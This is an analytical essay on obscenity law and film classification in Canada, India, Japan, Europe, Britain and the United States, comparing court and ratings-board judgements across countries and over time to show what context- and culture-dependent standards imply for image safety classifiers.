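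1. The conduct causes, or significantly risks, a harm to a value that the constitution or a similar fundamental law recognises. Examples are forcing unwilling people to witness it, predisposing others to antisocial behaviour, and injuring participants.
2. The harm is serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society.

Chief Justice McLachlin wanted a test based on evidence, because judges asked to identify the community's standard had tended to apply their own. The two dissenting justices objected that a society may have moral standards that are not only about preventing harm.

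The available evidence does not settle whether verdicts became more predictable, because court records don't show judges deciding the same tapes under both standards. The scattered evidence that exists suggests they may not have. In *R v Jorgensen* (1995), police bought eight tapes from an Ontario shop, all approved by the province's film board. A judge applying *Butler* found three of them obscene. The Supreme Court acquitted the shopkeeper because prosecutors had not shown that he knew what was in those three, and he had good reason to think them lawful.

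For years, Canadian customs officers held up books and magazines on their way to Little Sister's, a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver, while other shops imported some of the same titles without trouble. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that officials had treated the shop unfairly, but it blamed the officials and kept the *Butler* test. That may be right, but if officers treat the same book differently depending on the shop, the test isn't giving them much guidance.

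*Labaye* probably has made acquittal more likely, since the prosecution has more to prove. In 2012 a Montreal jury acquitted Rémy Couture, a special-effects artist who had put staged scenes of torture, murder and sexual violence on his website, even though sex with violence was supposed to be the easy category under *Butler*. The harm standard seems to have settled the status of ordinary explicit sex between adults. But for degrading or violent material, judges and jurors still have to predict how strangers will behave after seeing it, which is not much easier than guessing what the community would tolerate.

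### India and the caption

Indian courts used a version of *Hicklin* for half a century after the *Chatterley* case. They replaced it in a case about a photograph of the German tennis player Boris Becker and his fiancée, the actress Barbara Feltus, posing nude. Her father took the photograph, and the German magazine *Stern* published it. In 1993 an Indian sports magazine and a Calcutta newspaper reprinted it with an article. Becker is white and Feltus is dark-skinned, and the article described how Becker was using the picture and his fame to oppose racism in Germany. A local lawyer complained that the photograph would corrupt young minds.

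The Supreme Court of India ended a prosecution over a photograph of a nude woman in *Aveek Sarkar v State of West Bengal* (2014), nearly twenty-one years after the photograph appeared. It held that such a picture is not obscene in itself, and that judges should apply contemporary community standards from the point of view of an average person. Judges must also consider the picture's context and its message, which in this case was that love can defeat racial hatred.

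The Court might have cleared the photograph even without the article's message, because Becker's arm covered Feltus's breast and the judges did not think the picture would excite anyone's lust. But they treated the article as evidence about the picture, so the same pose with a leering headline would present an Indian court with a different case.

### Japan and the same photographs twice

Japan's Supreme Court ruled twice on books of photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe, whose exhibition led to the Cincinnati trial, and reached opposite results. These rulings come closest to a controlled experiment because the same court judged the same photographer's work.

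In 1992, Japanese customs officers stopped a catalogue of Robert Mapplethorpe's work at the border under a law against importing articles that harm public morals. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the catalogue contained obscene photographs and that the officers had acted lawfully. That autumn, Tokyo publisher Takashi Asai returned from a trip abroad with a copy of the Japanese edition of a large Mapplethorpe collection, which he had published in 1994. Customs officers at Narita airport took it from him, and he sued. In 2008 the same division of the Supreme Court, with different justices, decided by four votes to one that the book was not obscene.

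Five of the photographs were in both books. The 2008 majority acknowledged this but decided differently. It noted that Mapplethorpe had a high reputation as an artist and that the collection surveyed his whole career. The disputed pictures, which showed male genitals prominently, were in black and white and took up 19 of the book's 384 pages. The majority considered the book as a whole and did not think it appealed mainly to sexual interest. The Cincinnati judge, by contrast, had separated seven photographs from the other 168. Justice Horigome, dissenting, thought that pictures showing genitals so plainly were obscene whatever the merits of the book.

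Nobody can say how much of the reversal between the two rulings came from drift, meaning a change over time in how people judge the same material. The majority did mention that the two seizures had taken place at different times, but it also relied on the different make-up of the books, and the justices were new. In each case the justices applied the standards of the day on which officers seized the book, so the comparison covers 1992 to 1999, not 1999 to 2008.

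The rulings are much better evidence about context, because the two decisions differed on the same photographs. No classifier that scores one picture at a time could have matched both.

### Why the European court does not set one standard

Forty-six countries belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression but lets governments restrict it where necessary to protect morals, among other things. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a country has gone too far. The court has chosen not to use these cases to develop a common European idea of obscenity.

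*Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) concerned *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren with a chapter on sex. English magistrates convicted its publisher, Richard Handyside, under the 1959 Act, fined him £50 and had the copies destroyed. The book was on sale in much of Western Europe. Even within the United Kingdom, nobody prosecuted it in Northern Ireland, and a Scottish prosecution failed. The Strasbourg judges nevertheless ruled, by thirteen votes to one, that the conviction did not violate the Convention. They found no "uniform European conception of morals" in the laws of the member countries, and they thought national authorities were better placed to judge what their own societies needed. The discretion this leaves each country is called its margin of appreciation.

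The Court applied the same reasoning to pictures in *Müller and Others v Switzerland* (1988). Josef Felix Müller had painted three large canvases for an exhibition in Fribourg. They showed, among other things, sex between men and sex with animals. Entry was free and had no age limit, and a man complained after his young daughter reacted violently to the paintings. Swiss courts fined Müller and the organisers 300 francs each and confiscated the canvases, which he got back only in 1988. Müller pointed out that he had shown similar work elsewhere in Switzerland without trouble. The Strasbourg judges looked at the originals and upheld the fines by six votes to one. In their view, the conviction in Fribourg was not unreasonable just because people in other Swiss cities had accepted such work.

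Judge Spielmann noted in his dissent that such verdicts can later seem badly mistaken. A French court convicted Charles Baudelaire over *Les Fleurs du mal* in 1857, and France's highest court annulled the conviction in 1949.

In *Müller*, the Strasbourg judges decided only that Swiss courts could reasonably treat the paintings as obscene. They did not find that the paintings were harmful. A court in another country could have cleared them and also stayed within the discretion the Strasbourg court allows.

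### Britain's new list of forbidden depictions

Britain has since moved towards naming particular acts in law. In 2023 the government asked Gabby Bertin, a Conservative peer, to review the regulation of online pornography. She made 32 recommendations in *Creating a Safer World* (Bertin, 2025). According to Rape Crisis England & Wales' *Findings from the independent pornography review* (2025), they included banning depictions of incest and outlawing online any harmful pornography that is already illegal offline. Parliament acted on several of the recommendations in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the new offences took effect in England and Wales on 6 November 2026.

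| It is now an offence to possess or publish pornography that realistically shows | Do sound and accompanying information count? | Maximum sentence for possession |
|---|---|---|
| Strangulation or suffocation | No, only the image | 2 years |
| Penetrative sex between close relatives, or people pretending to be | Yes | 2 years |
| Sexual activity with someone who is, or is pretending to be, under 16 | Yes | 3 years |

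Publishing any of it carries up to five years in prison. Sex between step- or foster relatives counts only if one of them is, or is pretending to be, under 18.

Jurors now decide what a reasonable person would think a picture shows, rather than whether it corrupts anyone. This is much closer to the question a safety classifier answers. For two of the offences, though, jurors cannot decide from the picture alone. If two people have the same film of two unrelated adults having sex, but one copy came with a title presenting the adults as brother and sister, the owner of that copy may be committing a crime while the other owner is not.

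A picture's context can also make it lawful. The offences exempt works that the British film board has classified, but a scene loses the exemption if someone has evidently cut it out of the film for sexual arousal.

Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the arguments made in the House of Lords for the ban on strangulation in pornography. Bertin said that 40% of young women report being strangled during sex, and called the link between online violence and offline harm "undeniable". The minister, Baroness Levitt, said that pornography was influencing what young people think their partners expect, and that they don't always know how dangerous strangulation is. Strangulation is dangerous, and it is plausible that pornography has this influence. But the 40% figure measures how common the practice is, not where people learned it, so it can't on its own show that pornography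 is the cause or that a ban would make the practice rarer.

The supposed harm comes from viewers imitating what they see, so it does not matter whether the scene was real. Levitt explained that the scene could be acted or made by AI, as long as the people in it looked real. Parliament has in effect accepted this kind of reasoning for acted scenes between adults, while the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in 2002 even for computer-generated images of children.

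Davies (2026) argues in *Labour's 'extreme' porn ban is a threat to free speech* that the law should consider consent, exploitation and actual harm rather than what a scene depicts. He points to *Game of Thrones*, a television series full of incest and sexual violence that nobody proposes to ban. But the offences cover only images made mainly for sexual arousal, which weakens the comparison. His point about consent is stronger, but it concerns harm to performers, and the government is mostly worried about viewers. Levitt accepted that much of the material would not show an unlawful act, and gave this as a reason for the lower penalty for possession. Bertin rejected the charge of moralising, telling PoliticsHome that her review "wasn't remotely prudish" and that she wanted online spaces to have the same sort of rules as offline ones.

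In *Bad news for kinky Brits*, Cole (2026) warns that people could go to prison for filming their own consensual sex. The Act does give participants a defence for keeping such a recording, or for sharing it only with each other, if nobody suffered non-consensual harm, but they have to prove it. The Act's provision for Scotland is stricter and allows the defence only if no one was actually strangled or suffocated. A couple's recording of the same consensual act could therefore be defensible in England but not in Scotland.

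Vagueness is the objection with the most evidence so far. The Act does not define suffocation. Guidance in the Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that it generally means depriving someone of air in a way that affects their breathing, for instance by covering the mouth and nose or compressing the chest. The guidance leaves each case to the court. *Labour must not be the Mary Whitehouse party* (Soft Power, 2026) quotes a Labour MP who assured a sex worker, in a post the MP later deleted, that face-sitting was "unlikely to be prohibited" if it did not obstruct breathing.

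Websites acted before a court had clarified the law. *UK porn site will revoke access to 17 fetish categories* (Wells, 2026) reports that the platform iWantClips announced it would withdraw seventeen categories from British customers, including "trampling fantasy" and "jeans face sitting", along with films in those categories that customers had already bought. Performers told Cole that another site, Clips4Sale, had removed hundreds of their videos, many of which they believed to be lawful. Some performers may be wrong, but sites have reason to remove lawful films too, because leaving up an unlawful film risks prosecution, while taking down a lawful one loses only a few sales.

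## How film boards reach a rating and what happens when it is disputed

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) watches films before the public does, so British distributors, unlike those websites, don't have to guess what the authorities will accept. The BBFC is an independent, non-profit body that rates cinema films on behalf of the local councils that license cinemas. It has five main ratings: U (suitable for all), PG (parental guidance), 12A (children under 12 need an adult with them), 15 and 18 (nobody under that age may see the film). In 2025 it rated 1,315 cinema films, a record. According to the BBFC, 45% of them got a 15, 35% a 12A and 4% an 18.

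With five ratings, the board can make finer distinctions than a jury can. But it still has to choose one rating for a film on the border between 12A and 15, so each border works like a classifier's threshold.

### One film at the British board

*It Ends with Us* is an American drama about a woman whose partner becomes violent. The BBFC rated it on 30 July 2024, three months after its current guidelines took effect.

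Two compliance officers watch each cinema film together. According to the BBFC's *Student FAQs*, they tag issues such as swearing, violence or nudity, and consider the context, tone and impact of a scene. They then write a short report, recommend a rating and draft the content advice that appears beside it. The report goes to an approval team. Managers send the most difficult films to the Statutory Classifiers, a small panel that includes the board's president.

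The BBFC's *It Ends with Us* (2024) describes the film's content under eight headings, most of which cover fairly mild material. The swearing goes no further than words like "shit", and the sex scenes contain no nudity. The exception is a scene in which a man forces himself on his fiancée until she stops him and escapes. The film does not show graphic details, but the scene is sustained, emphasises the woman's distress and returns later in a flashback.

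The guidelines require any sexual threat at 12A to be brief, and this scene is long, so it probably decided the 15 rating. The officers also noted that the film handles domestic abuse responsibly and sensitively, which counted in its favour but didn't exempt the scene from the requirement to be brief.

The BBFC explains how much treatment matters in its guide to sexual violence, which describes four earlier decisions:

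| Film | What happens | How the film treats it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Color Purple* | A father sexually abuses his daughter, who has two children | Undetailed references, abusers whom the film clearly criticises, uplifting songs | 12A |
| *Sound of Freedom* | Traffickers kidnap and abuse children | Discreet images, but a bleak tone and threats to children throughout | 15 |
| *Tár* | A famous conductor grooms younger women | Abuse almost entirely off screen, by a character who at first seems likeable | 15 |
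| *The Last Duel* | A squire rapes a knight's wife | The attack appears from both his and her point of view | 18 |

*The Color Purple* and *Sound of Freedom* both concern the sexual abuse of children, and neither shows much of it. The board put them in different categories mainly because of tone. The distributor of *Sound of Freedom* had asked for a 12A, so the distributor and the board disagreed about the film's category even though both knew it well.

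*Tár* would be the hardest of the four to judge from images alone. A program could examine every frame and find very little to flag, because the board was concerned that younger viewers' sympathy for an abuser might confuse them. According to the guide, such viewers need to see a film condemn sexual abuse very clearly.

The four films differ in many ways besides tone, and the board chose them to illustrate its own rules. They are therefore better evidence of how it reasons than of whether it reasons consistently.

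In March 2024 the BBFC's Statutory Classifiers discussed *The Rev*, a documentary about a vicar convicted of mutilating corpses, which includes a close-up of what appears to be a real severed penis. *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024) records that they accepted a 15 because the shot was brief and the film was a true-crime documentary. At the same meeting they considered *Saltburn*, a thriller in which a student undresses and grinds against a fresh grave. They thought it was on the border between 15 and 18, but its darkly comic tone kept it at 15.

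A year earlier the board had given an 18 to a television episode in which a man kills a woman with blows that the camera barely shows. The BBFC (2023) called this an unusual 18, given how discreetly the injuries were shown. It cited the realism, the familiar setting, the context of domestic abuse and the time spent on her death. *Gladiator II*, which has a bloody beheading, got a 15 under the new guidelines. The BBFC's *What you need to know about Gladiator II* says that fans of the first film were unlikely to be surprised by the violence.

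The episode shows much less visible injury than *The Rev* and *Gladiator II*, but the board gave it a higher rating than either. That order may be right for teenage viewers, but a classifier trained on these ratings and shown only single frames would have to learn to rate a severed head as milder than a bruise.

Some British rules don't depend on context. Since May 2024, words such as "bitch" and "dick" have required at least a 12A "regardless of context", according to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines are here* (2024), because parents wanted less of this language in PG films.

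### The American board's votes and fixed rules

In the United States, the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big studios, runs a film rating board with the cinema owners' association. The system is voluntary, although Motion Picture Association members must use it. The ratings are G (all ages), PG, PG-13 (a stronger warning about children under 13), R (under-17s need a parent or guardian) and NC-17 (no one aged 17 or under).

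Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), film raters must be parents with a child between five and fifteen when they join, may have no other tie to the entertainment industry, and serve for up to seven years. After watching a film, each rater fills in a preliminary ballot. The group then discusses the film and agrees on a rating, and each rater fills in a final ballot listing the content they think requires that rating.

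The raters are supposed to predict what most American parents would think, leaving aside the film's quality or social value. A jury applying community standards has a similar task, but the raters see hundreds of films. The board rates around 700 a year, according to NBC DFW.

Raters write the preliminary ballots before they talk to each other, so these ballots would be excellent evidence on whether competent judges agree. But the association keeps all ballots confidential, and outsiders see only the agreed rating. Consensus labels in an image dataset leave out disagreements in much the same way.

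Several of the American rules set a minimum rating:

| Content | Lowest rating |
|---|---|
| Any drug use | PG-13 |
| More than brief nudity | PG-13 |
| One use of a harsh sexual swearword, as an expletive | PG-13 |
| Two or more uses, or one use in a sexual sense | R |

The raters can override the last rule by a two-thirds vote if they believe most parents would accept the words in context. A film's theme alone can't raise its rating above PG-13, whereas in Britain theme was a large part of the reason *Tár* was rated 15.

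Fixed rules are predictable. A studio can count the swearwords in a script before shooting a scene, whereas a magazine publisher had no comparable test under *Redrup*. But the count may not match what parents think. In a 2022 survey for the rating board, 1,500 parents each rated sixteen invented films from short descriptions. The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents’ Views on Movie Ratings* reports that at five uses of the "F-word" they were evenly split between PG-13 and R. Presumably most would have accepted two uses in a PG-13 film. They were reading descriptions, though, and might react differently to hearing the word five times in a cinema next to their child.

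One father in the survey had the opposite complaint. He had seen a very dark film with little or no blood and mostly implied violence, and he would not have wanted his ten-year-old to watch it. He admitted it was "a rough one to rate".

### Disputed ratings and what changed

When a board changes its decision on a film, the images may have changed, or the context, evidence, judges or rules may have. *Straw Dogs*, Sam Peckinpah's 1971 thriller, is unusually informative because the BBFC refused and then passed the same version.

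The film is about an American academic and his English wife, Amy, who move to a Cornish village. Her former boyfriend rapes her, and during the attack she appears to accept it and then to respond. A second man then rapes her, and her reaction is unambiguous. The board passed the film for cinemas in 1971 after the makers toned down some of the violence, but several local councils banned it.

Home video let viewers replay the first rape without the rest of the film, and the board feared that this would feed the fantasies of potential offenders. When a new law required video releases to have their own certificates, the BBFC's director declined to give *Straw Dogs* one, and it left the shops in 1988. The mass shooting at Hungerford the year before had also made people more sensitive about violent videos.

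In March 1999 the board formally refused a version that American distributors had shortened. Another company submitted the uncut film, and the board refused that too. But in 2002 it passed the uncut film at 18.

According to the BBFC's *Straw Dogs (1971)*, new guidelines had in the meantime put more weight on the right of adults to choose what they watch, and the board had sought outside opinions. It showed the film to clinical psychologists who worked with sex offenders, and they did not think it would encourage an interest in rape. They thought Amy's reaction to the second attack, and her later flashbacks, undermined any suggestion that she had welcomed the assault. The board also showed the film to 26 members of the public. Twenty wanted it passed uncut at 18, five wanted minor cuts and one wanted a ban.

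The images were the same and the film was still intended for home video, but the evidence and the rules had changed. It is hard to tell which change mattered more, because nobody had shown the film to a similar panel in 1999, and such a panel might already have accepted it. The psychologists gave an expert opinion about harm, which is better than a guess but does not measure what viewers did. A critic in The Independent's *So what has changed in 30 years to make 'Straw Dogs' acceptable* found the board's reasoning surprising, because the contrast between the two attacks could imply that the first was a "good" rape.

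In 2010 the American board gave *Blue Valentine*, a drama about a failing marriage, an NC-17 because of a scene in which a husband performs oral sex on his wife. The rating would have cost the film money, since some cinemas refuse to show NC-17 films. Its distributor, the Weinstein Company, would not cut the scene and appealed, so different judges considered the same film.

On 8 December a 14-member appeals board voted unanimously to lower the rating to R, according to Filmmaker Magazine's *"Blue Valentine" NC-17 Rating Overturned*. The company had brought a 200-page dossier with letters from parents and psychologists, along with thousands of tweets. It had also held a test screening in Kansas City, where it said about 80% of the audience favoured an R.

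The Los Angeles Times' *‘Blue Valentine’ wins an ‘R’ rating on appeal* (2010) reports that three of that year's six appeals succeeded, but only the one for *Blue Valentine* changed an NC-17 to an R.

The film had not been changed, but the appeals board heard new evidence, most of it gathered by a company with a financial interest in the film. The board was also made up differently from the group that set the original rating. Under the 2020 rules, studios and cinema chains choose most of its members, who don't have to be parents of young children. Members may not hear an appeal in which their own company has an interest, and they can overturn a rating only if it was "clearly erroneous". Because the proceedings are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the new evidence or the different membership led to the new rating. Campaigning was evidently not enough by itself, since at about the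 same time the association rejected an appeal to lower *The King's Speech*, another Weinstein release, from R to PG-13 (AceShowbiz, 2010).

The descriptor printed with the rating also changed. The NC-17 was for "a scene of explicit sexual content", and the R was for "strong graphic sexual content, language and a beating", although the beating had been in the film all along. American descriptors name only the content strong enough to justify the rating, so a parent can learn more about a film's violence when its rating is lowered.

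The association added PG-13 to its scale in 1984, after American parents complained that summer about two PG films. In *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* a priest pulls the beating heart out of a living man, and in *Gremlins* a woman kills one of the creatures in a microwave oven. The next rating up, R, seemed too severe for adventure films aimed partly at children. Steven Spielberg, who had directed the first film and was an executive producer of the second, suggested a rating in between, and the association introduced it on 1 July.

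Both films kept their PG. The raters had to choose between a label that was too weak and one that was too strong, and more care would not have fixed that. The new rating solved the problem for films of this kind, but it also created a border between PG-13 and R, where people now argue about counting swearwords.

### Cutting a film to fit

A lower rating usually means a larger potential audience, so distributors aim for one. In Britain they can request a particular rating. If the film doesn't qualify, the board may suggest cuts, and the distributor either makes them or accepts the higher rating, as the BBFC's *How films get classified* explains.

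Some cuts are tiny. In July 2025, Disney removed one spoken sexual reference from an item listed under the comedy *The Roses*, probably a trailer, and got a PG instead of a 12A. The BBFC's *The Roses* (2025) also lists the feature film, which is full of much stronger language and sexual references.

Others remove a whole type of content. Melon Farmers, a website that tracks film censorship, quotes the board's advice to Universal on an unfinished version of a 2026 film. The film was heading for a 12A, but could get a PG without its moments of injury detail and dangerous behaviour, which included the use of a knife, fireworks and references to tattooing. Universal removed those moments. Melon Farmers also reports that the distributor of *Aghathiyaa*, a 2025 Indian mystery, cut strong violence to get a 12A when an uncut 15 was available.

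Removing a knife and fireworks plausibly made these films less harmful, if the worry is that children copy what they see. The benefit is less clear with *Aquaman*, a 2018 superhero film. A viewer who compared versions for Melon Farmers (2018) found that the British one still shows an attacker slashing the hero's back, but with the spurt of blood digitally erased. Removing this sign of injury may spare a nervous eight-year-old some distress, but it doesn't teach anyone that blades are dangerous.

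The shortened *Straw Dogs* is the clearest case of a cut that backfired, at least in the board's opinion. The American distributors had removed much of the second rape, the attack in which Amy's distress was unmistakable. According to The Independent's *Censors pass 'Straw Dogs' for video release*, this left the possible impression that she was enjoying the rape. Someone counting seconds of sexual violence would have preferred the cut version, but the board wanted further cuts to it and passed the longer version three years later.

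This resembles over-optimisation of a reward, but the evidence on harm is limited. It consists of judgements about how viewers would understand a scene, and the boards' records include no comparison between people who saw the cut version and people who saw the original.

Cutting a film to get a lower rating doesn't always work, because a board watches the result and can refuse the rating. The makers of *Jolly LLB 3*, an Indian courtroom comedy, cut it in the hope of a 12A but still got a 15, according to Melon Farmers. In Australia, the distributor of *Gladiator II* released a shortened version with a lower rating that it had applied itself. Melon Farmers (2024) reported that the Australian Classification Board later overruled that rating.

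Repeated viewing can make human judges less sensitive, too. The American rules let the chairperson space out screenings of successive versions to avoid "diminished sensitivity" among the raters. The police officers in *Clayton and Halsey* had similarly lost sensitivity to indecent photographs. Repeated viewing doesn't affect a classifier in this way. But a distributor might try a handful of versions, while a training run can produce many thousands of pictures and adjust the generator after each batch, usually with nobody checking what has gone missing.

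Official records also understate the practice. Distributors sometimes shorten a film before they submit it, and the BBFC then lists that version as uncut.

### Instagram's borrowed rating

In October 2025 Meta announced that the content filters on Instagram's accounts for teenagers would be "guided by" the PG-13 rating. The Motion Picture Association objected the same day and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. The letter, quoted in Engadget's *Meta will "substantially reduce" describing Instagram teen accounts as PG-13*, called Meta's claim "literally false and highly misleading". The association argued that the label infringed its trademark and would confuse parents. It also feared that parents who saw unsuitable posts under a PG-13 label might stop trusting the rating on films.

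Meta first changed the wording, in December, to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". On 31 March 2026, Meta and the Motion Picture Association announced a settlement under which Meta would substantially reduce its references to PG-13 from 15 April and add a disclaimer. The association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) includes the full disclaimer, which informs parents that the association does not rate anything on Instagram and that Meta's moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board".

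The filters stayed the same. Meta said it had reviewed its policies against the film criteria and parents' feedback, and that this was "not changing". Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram’s Use Of ‘PG-13’* called the dispute silly from the start and said that borrowing a familiar rating made some sense as a way to communicate with parents.

The association had a point about the procedure, though the trademark dispute itself may have been silly. A PG-13 on a film means that a group of parents watched all of it and agreed on the rating. Meta applied the written criteria to posts without those parents. The results could still be close to what the parents would have decided, and giving a rating board a sample of posts would test this. The settlement didn't require such a test, so it is little evidence of how well the filters work.

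### Where the comparison with classifiers stops

Film ratings indicate which ages a film is suitable for. An 18 doesn't mean that a film is harmful, and under the American rules NC-17 is not a negative judgement. The nearest equivalent to an "unsafe" label is the BBFC's power to refuse to classify a film, which concerns harm to adult viewers or harm caused by their behaviour. Treating every 18 as "unsafe" would mislabel many ordinary films for adults as harmful.

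The boards also work under much easier conditions. Distributors pay them to watch finished, professionally made films, and the distributors can explain a scene or contest a decision. The BBFC has started using an AI tool to flag scenes, but its officers still set the final ratings. They can do this for 1,315 cinema films a year, but it would hardly be possible for the hundreds of millions of images that OpenAI filtered for DALL·E 2.

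Above all, a board sees the whole work, while a classifier usually gets one image. This limits what we can learn about classifiers from film ratings, because many of the boards' reasons, such as an uplifting ending or a character's later distress, can't be found in a single picture. A classifier that ignores them isn't necessarily making a mistake, because if the picture circulates by itself, its viewers won't have the rest of the film either.

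In 1988, the BBFC worried that people would replay one scene of *Straw Dogs* at home. In 2002, it relied on the surrounding story to pass the film. That was reasonable for people who would watch the whole film, but it largely did not address the worry about people replaying the scene on its own.

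## How ratings of films differ between countries and over time

A single disputed film can reveal a lot about how a ratings board reasons, but to find out how often boards disagree, researchers have compared hundreds of ratings at a time. Hollywood films suit this work because many countries rate them separately and audiences mostly see the same version of each film everywhere.

### The same films before different boards

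The New Zealand Classification Office's *Comparing classifications 2012 & 2013* (2014) compares New Zealand's ratings of 260 films with those of Australia, Britain, Singapore, the United States and the Canadian province of Ontario. The office ranked each place's ratings from weakest to strictest and gave each rating a score. British ratings were similar to New Zealand's for 75% of the films, but American ratings for only 18%.

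Some of that gap probably comes from the American scale. The United States has only two restricted ratings, and 87% of the films got an R. New Zealand divides such films among several categories, including an unrestricted M (for mature audiences of 16 and over), R13, R15, R16 and R18. An American and a New Zealand rater could agree completely about which of two films is stronger and still count as inconsistent, because the American rater has no separate labels for them.

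The same comparison includes 112 video games, which show how much ratings depend on the available labels. In 2012, only 14% of Australia's game ratings were consistent with New Zealand's. The figure rose to 49% in 2013, when Australia began using an R18+ category for games. The games differed from year to year, but Australian opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in twelve months.

The sample also contains only films for mature audiences, so the 75% agreement does not cover family films. New Zealand copies Australian or British ratings for milder films, so including those would have inflated the agreement.

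Leenders and Eliashberg (2011), in *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings*, compared nine countries' ratings of mostly Hollywood films from April 1996 to the end of 2000. They converted each rating into the youngest age at which a child could watch the film without an adult.

| Country | Average minimum age | Films |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.14 | 227 |
| Australia | 12.99 | 157 |
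| United Kingdom | 12.81 | 135 |
| Germany | 10.76 | 136 |
| Sweden | 10.61 | 107 |
| Hong Kong | 10.38 | 73 |
| Spain | 7.70 | 122 |
| Italy | 2.69 | 26 |
| France | 1.55 | 93 |

These averages come from different sets of films, and Italy's is based on only 26. But Leenders and Eliashberg also compared each country with the United States on the films that both had rated. For the 93 films in the French sample, the American average was 14.04, so the choice of films can't explain the gap. Cuts can't explain much of it either, because similar differences remained among films with the same running time in both countries.

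The exact French figure is doubtful because the paper also reports that 66% of films in France are open to all ages. The lowest French restriction is 12, so the other 34% would bring the average to at least 4. France would still be among the most lenient of the nine.

The United States is the strictest country in this table, but New Zealand's censors found American film ratings more lenient than their own, and their own more lenient than Britain's. The difference is mostly due to the R rating, which allows a parent to bring even a young child. Leenders and Eliashberg counted an R as a minimum age of 17, while the New Zealand censors treated any rating that lets parents bring children in as weaker than a fixed age limit. Both choices are reasonable, so there is no single answer to which country is stricter. Anyone who converts national ratings into "safe" and "unsafe" has to make the same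 choice, and it can reverse the order of the countries.

Leenders and Eliashberg also examined why some boards are stricter. Boards that included experts in fields such as psychology or paediatrics set minimum ages 8.3 years lower, after adjusting for the films' content and the countries' cultures. Each additional board member was associated with a minimum age about 0.2 years higher. The paper suggests that a government wanting stricter ratings could appoint a larger board with more laypeople.

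That advice goes well beyond the evidence. Only France and Italy had experts on their boards, so the 8.3 years is essentially the gap between those two countries and the other seven, and anything else France and Italy have in common could explain it. The analysis uses about a thousand ratings, but they come from only nine boards, which is very few for separating the effects of three board traits and three measures of national culture. Board size is also a shaky explanation, because the American board was the largest, with eleven members, but Britain was nearly as strict with two. Experts may still worry less than parents do. The psychologists whom the BBFC consulted about *Straw Dogs* were calmer about the film than the board had been.

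### What each country minds most

Countries worry about different things in films, so one harm score is not enough for all their rating boards. It would be enough if some boards were simply stricter than others, because each country could then set its own threshold.

Price, Palsson and Gentile (2014) estimated how much sex, violence and profanity each count towards a mature rating in different countries. They used scores for over 1,000 films from Screen It and Kids in Mind, two companies that measure this content. Scandinavian countries gave the least weight to sex and the most to violence. The United States and Asian countries gave the most weight to sex. Among English-speaking countries, the United States also gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. The researchers found the American approach puzzling because the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence.

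A larger analysis gave similar results. For *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, the film researcher Stephen Follows collected the ratings that boards in 44 countries gave to 5,918 films from 2000 to 2023. He calculated the correlation in each country between a film's rating and the amount of sex in it, then did the same for violence. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rise exactly in step with the amount of sex or violence, and 0 would mean no relationship.

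| Country | Sex | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Denmark | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Norway | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| United Kingdom | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Singapore | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The order of countries is different again for swearing. Follows's *Which countries are most offended by swearing in films?* puts the United States and South Africa first, at 0.67, and Italy last, at 0.32.

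These correlations don't measure strictness. A very lenient board could score close to 1 if the few films it restricted were the most violent. A board that gives nearly every film the same rating will score low on everything, which may be why Italy is also near the bottom for violence, at 0.38. Follows also calculated each correlation separately, so the figure for swearing may partly reflect violence in films that contain plenty of both. He built his content measures partly from the boards' own information, including that of the American and British boards, which could make those two look more consistent than they are. The Scandinavian result is better supported because Price and colleagues found it using content scores from outside the boards.

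American parents seem to share their board's priorities. In November 2025 the Motion Picture Association ran a new version of its 2022 survey. This time 1,502 parents rated invented films on a scale from 1 to 100, where PG covers 10 to 36 and PG-13 covers 37 to 63. A film with no nudity or other troubling content scored 33 on average. Adding a painting or sculpture of a nude raised the score to 39, enough for a PG-13, and a brief view of a woman's bare breasts raised it to 52. Across the descriptions, nudity affected the rating most, followed by violence and then language. This ranking might have been different if the survey had included more graphic violence, since the most graphic it described showed only "some blood".

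In *Miller*, Chief Justice Burger contrasted the community standards of Maine and Mississippi with those of Las Vegas and New York. In the survey regions that contain those four places, between 56% and 59% of parents were very or extremely concerned about sexual content. BBFC (2019) likewise reports that opinions on film classification vary very little between regions of Britain. The American survey regions are much larger than the counties from which juries are drawn, and the survey reached only 55 parents in New England, so the averages could easily hide local differences. Still, the regional differences look small compared with those between Sweden and Singapore.

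### Two boards that can't share a label

A small invented example shows why different priorities are worse for a shared label than different levels of strictness. Film A scores 8 for violence and 1 for sex, and film B scores 2 for violence and 7 for sex. Each board adds up the two scores after weighting them, and restricts a film if the total is above 5. Board 1 cares mostly about violence:

total = 0.8 × violence + 0.2 × sex

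Board 2 uses the same weights the other way round.

| | Violence | Sex | Board 1's total | Board 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 8 | 1 | 6.6 (restricted) | 2.4 (open) |
| Film B | 2 | 7 | 3.0 (open) | 6.0 (restricted) |

Board 1 restricts only film A and Board 2 restricts only film B, so neither board is stricter, and they agree completely about what the films contain. If both boards had to use the same binary label for each film, labelling A "unsafe" would give Board 2 a false positive, and labelling it "safe" would give Board 1 a false negative. Either label for B would also be wrong for one board, so any pair of labels would be wrong in two of the four judgements.

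Replacing the label with a harm score and letting each board choose its own threshold helps a little. If the score ranks A above B, Board 1 can put its threshold between them and get both films right. Board 2 wants to restrict B and leave A open, but any threshold low enough to catch B also catches A, so it gets at least one film wrong. Ranking B above A moves the mistake to Board 1, and giving the films equal scores leaves each board with one mistake. No single scale can get all four judgements right, however accurate it is and whatever thresholds the boards choose. Separate scores for violence and sex could reproduce both boards' decisions exactly.

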